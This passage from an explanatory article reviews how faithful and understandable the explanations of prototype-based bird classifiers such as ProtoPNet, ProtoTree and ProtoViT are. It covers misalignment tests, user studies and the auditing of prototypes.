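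Transparency does not require people and the network to agree on similarity. Someone who knew that a network ignored color, for example, could allow for this and still follow its comparisons. The compression experiment is a more serious problem for ProtoPNet because a person could not have learned from the explanations what the network was using.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) got a later prototype network to classify bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing the birds with pictures of cars.

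### Does the box show what mattered?

ProtoPNet draws a box around the region that best matches a prototype. Each patch vector can depend on pixels far outside the box, but viewers will probably assume that the similarity depends only on the pixels inside it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They took the strongest match in each test photograph, left its box untouched, and adjusted the pixels outside the box to make the similarity as low as possible. The similarity fell by 24% on average, which shows that it depended partly on pixels outside the box. ProtoPNet's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

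This problem is largely fixable. Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles in the training photographs and penalised the network if a match changed when they hid everything outside the matched region. After this training, the same test reduced the similarity by only 1.7%, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.0%. The penalty lengthened training by about 40%.

Some boxes are misleading because of how developers draw them. The usual method enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, which is imprecise. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) examined ProtoTree, a later model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. With the usual method, 35.4% of its prototypes seemed to show the background rather than a bird. With a method that traces the similarity back through the network, only 0.5% did.

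A more accurate picture is not always easier to understand. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) found that the tracing method tended to highlight edges. For one duck species, it highlighted the beak, while the prototype's picture showed the back of the head.

### What people learned from the explanations

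In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on people recruited online, with 50 participants per task. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and had to pick the correct prediction. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

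| Result | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 73.2% | 66.0% | 50% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 53.6% | 62.8% | 50% |
| Picked the correct prediction out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% | 25% |

People found ProtoPNet's explanations somewhat more convincing when the model was right, but they still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions. The four-way task used only photographs that the prototype models had classified correctly, so it provides little evidence about whether explanations reveal errors. People did better on that task with GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights important regions of an image, picking the correct prediction 71.2% of the time.

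People can recognise a correct prediction without understanding how the model reached it, so a more direct test of understanding is whether they agree with the model about which patches are similar. For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship either, but judging by their statistics, they compared only about ten data points and could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

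ProtoTree's poor results probably did not come from its tree structure, because participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. People can easily check whether a debt is above 5, but checking whether two patches are similar is much harder if the network judges similarity differently from them.

The study has limits. Participants had little experience with machine learning, and Kim and colleagues left out most of ProtoPNet's technical details to keep the task manageable. People who saw all the similarities and weights could have worked out the model's prediction by addition, but not whether it was correct. Bird experts might have done better.

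*This Looks Like Those* (2023), co-written by two of ProtoPNet's designers, shows several training patches for each prototype so that people can see what the patches have in common. In its user study, people got 62.1% of answers right with these explanations. With ProtoPNet's they got 51.5%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

### Later models

The same two designers also worked on ProtoViT, which Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. ProtoViT replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Each prototype has up to four small pieces that can match neighbouring patches in different arrangements, so it can adapt to a bird's pose better than a fixed rectangle.

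Ma and colleagues repeated the test by Sacha and colleagues on ProtoViT. The last two columns show what happened after changes outside the box:

| Model | Main difference from ProtoPNet | Accuracy | Accuracy after changes | Fall in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | | 76.4% | 68.2% | 23.7% |
| TesNet | Compares the directions of vectors | 81.6% | 75.8% | 3.4% |
| ProtoPool | Shares prototypes between species | 80.8% | 76.0% | 11.2% |
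| ProtoTree | Arranges prototypes in a tree | 82.5% | 70.4% | 6.5% |
| ProtoViT | Uses a vision transformer | 85.4% | 82.8% | 2.9% |

ProtoViT was also slightly more accurate than the same transformer without prototypes, which scored 84.3%. However, its boxes moved by 21.7% after the changes, almost as much as ProtoPNet's, which moved by 24.0%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains and note that convolutional networks have it too.

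They also asked ten people with some background in machine learning to rate how well they understood each model's reasoning and how confident they were. The combined score was 13.4 out of 16 for ProtoViT and 5.8 for ProtoPNet. The participants found ProtoViT's pictures easier to read, but this doesn't show that they understood its comparisons. Baniecki and Biecek used ProtoViT for their experiment with pictures of cars.

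Other researchers measure the quality of prototypes without asking people. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced two scores that use labels for the birds' body parts. Consistency is the share of prototypes that match the same body part in different photographs, and stability is the share that still match the same part when the photographs have added noise.

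*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) extracts prototypes from an ordinary network after training. Across several underlying networks, the method beat earlier prototype models by 4 to 9 percentage points on consistency and 11 to 24 on stability. Building prototypes into a model therefore does not guarantee better prototypes. These scores also don't answer the main question of which feature a prototype responds to, since one that always matches a bird's beak could be responding to its color, shape or texture.

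LucidPPN is meant to answer part of that question by separating color from shape. *OPAL* (2026) criticizes LucidPPN for depending on another model to find the parts first. OPAL and the model in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) both keep prototypes distinct by using orthonormal vectors, which are at right angles to each other. This should reduce duplicates, but people still can't interpret the vectors.

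### Surveying the prototypes

An auditor who spent ten seconds on each of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes could review them all in under six hours and might find some mistakes, such as a prototype that shows water instead of a bird. Chen and colleagues remove many such prototypes automatically by finding those whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species.

The list of prototypes is also repetitive. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. ProtoTree avoids much of this repetition, but the version that Kim and colleagues evaluated still had 511 tests. Participants in their pilot found the full explanations overwhelming, so the researchers asked people in the main study to judge only the last two tests on a path.

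Even when no two prototypes are duplicates, a prototype's picture does not show what else will match it. In a ProtoPNet that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained on everyday objects, a prototype of a snowmobile's skis also matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. When they rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of the rotated image's three best matches was a patch of background from a photograph of another species.

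Chen and colleagues also search the dataset for the patches that best match each prototype. One prototype's nearest patches all showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses, and an auditor can learn much more from these than from a single picture. But this check covers only the available photographs. In the compression experiment, an auditor who looked only at compressed photographs of the affected species could have found sensible matches and missed the problem.

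An auditor can use the lender's prototypes to calculate which incomes and debts lead to a refusal, but nobody can do the same for ProtoPNet, because its boundaries lie between vectors that people can't translate into descriptions of birds. Its prototypes usefully show which examples the model relies on, but they don't make it globally transparent. ProtoPNet is also only partly transparent locally, because a person can see exactly how much each match added to a species' score but not why the network gave the patches a high similarity score.
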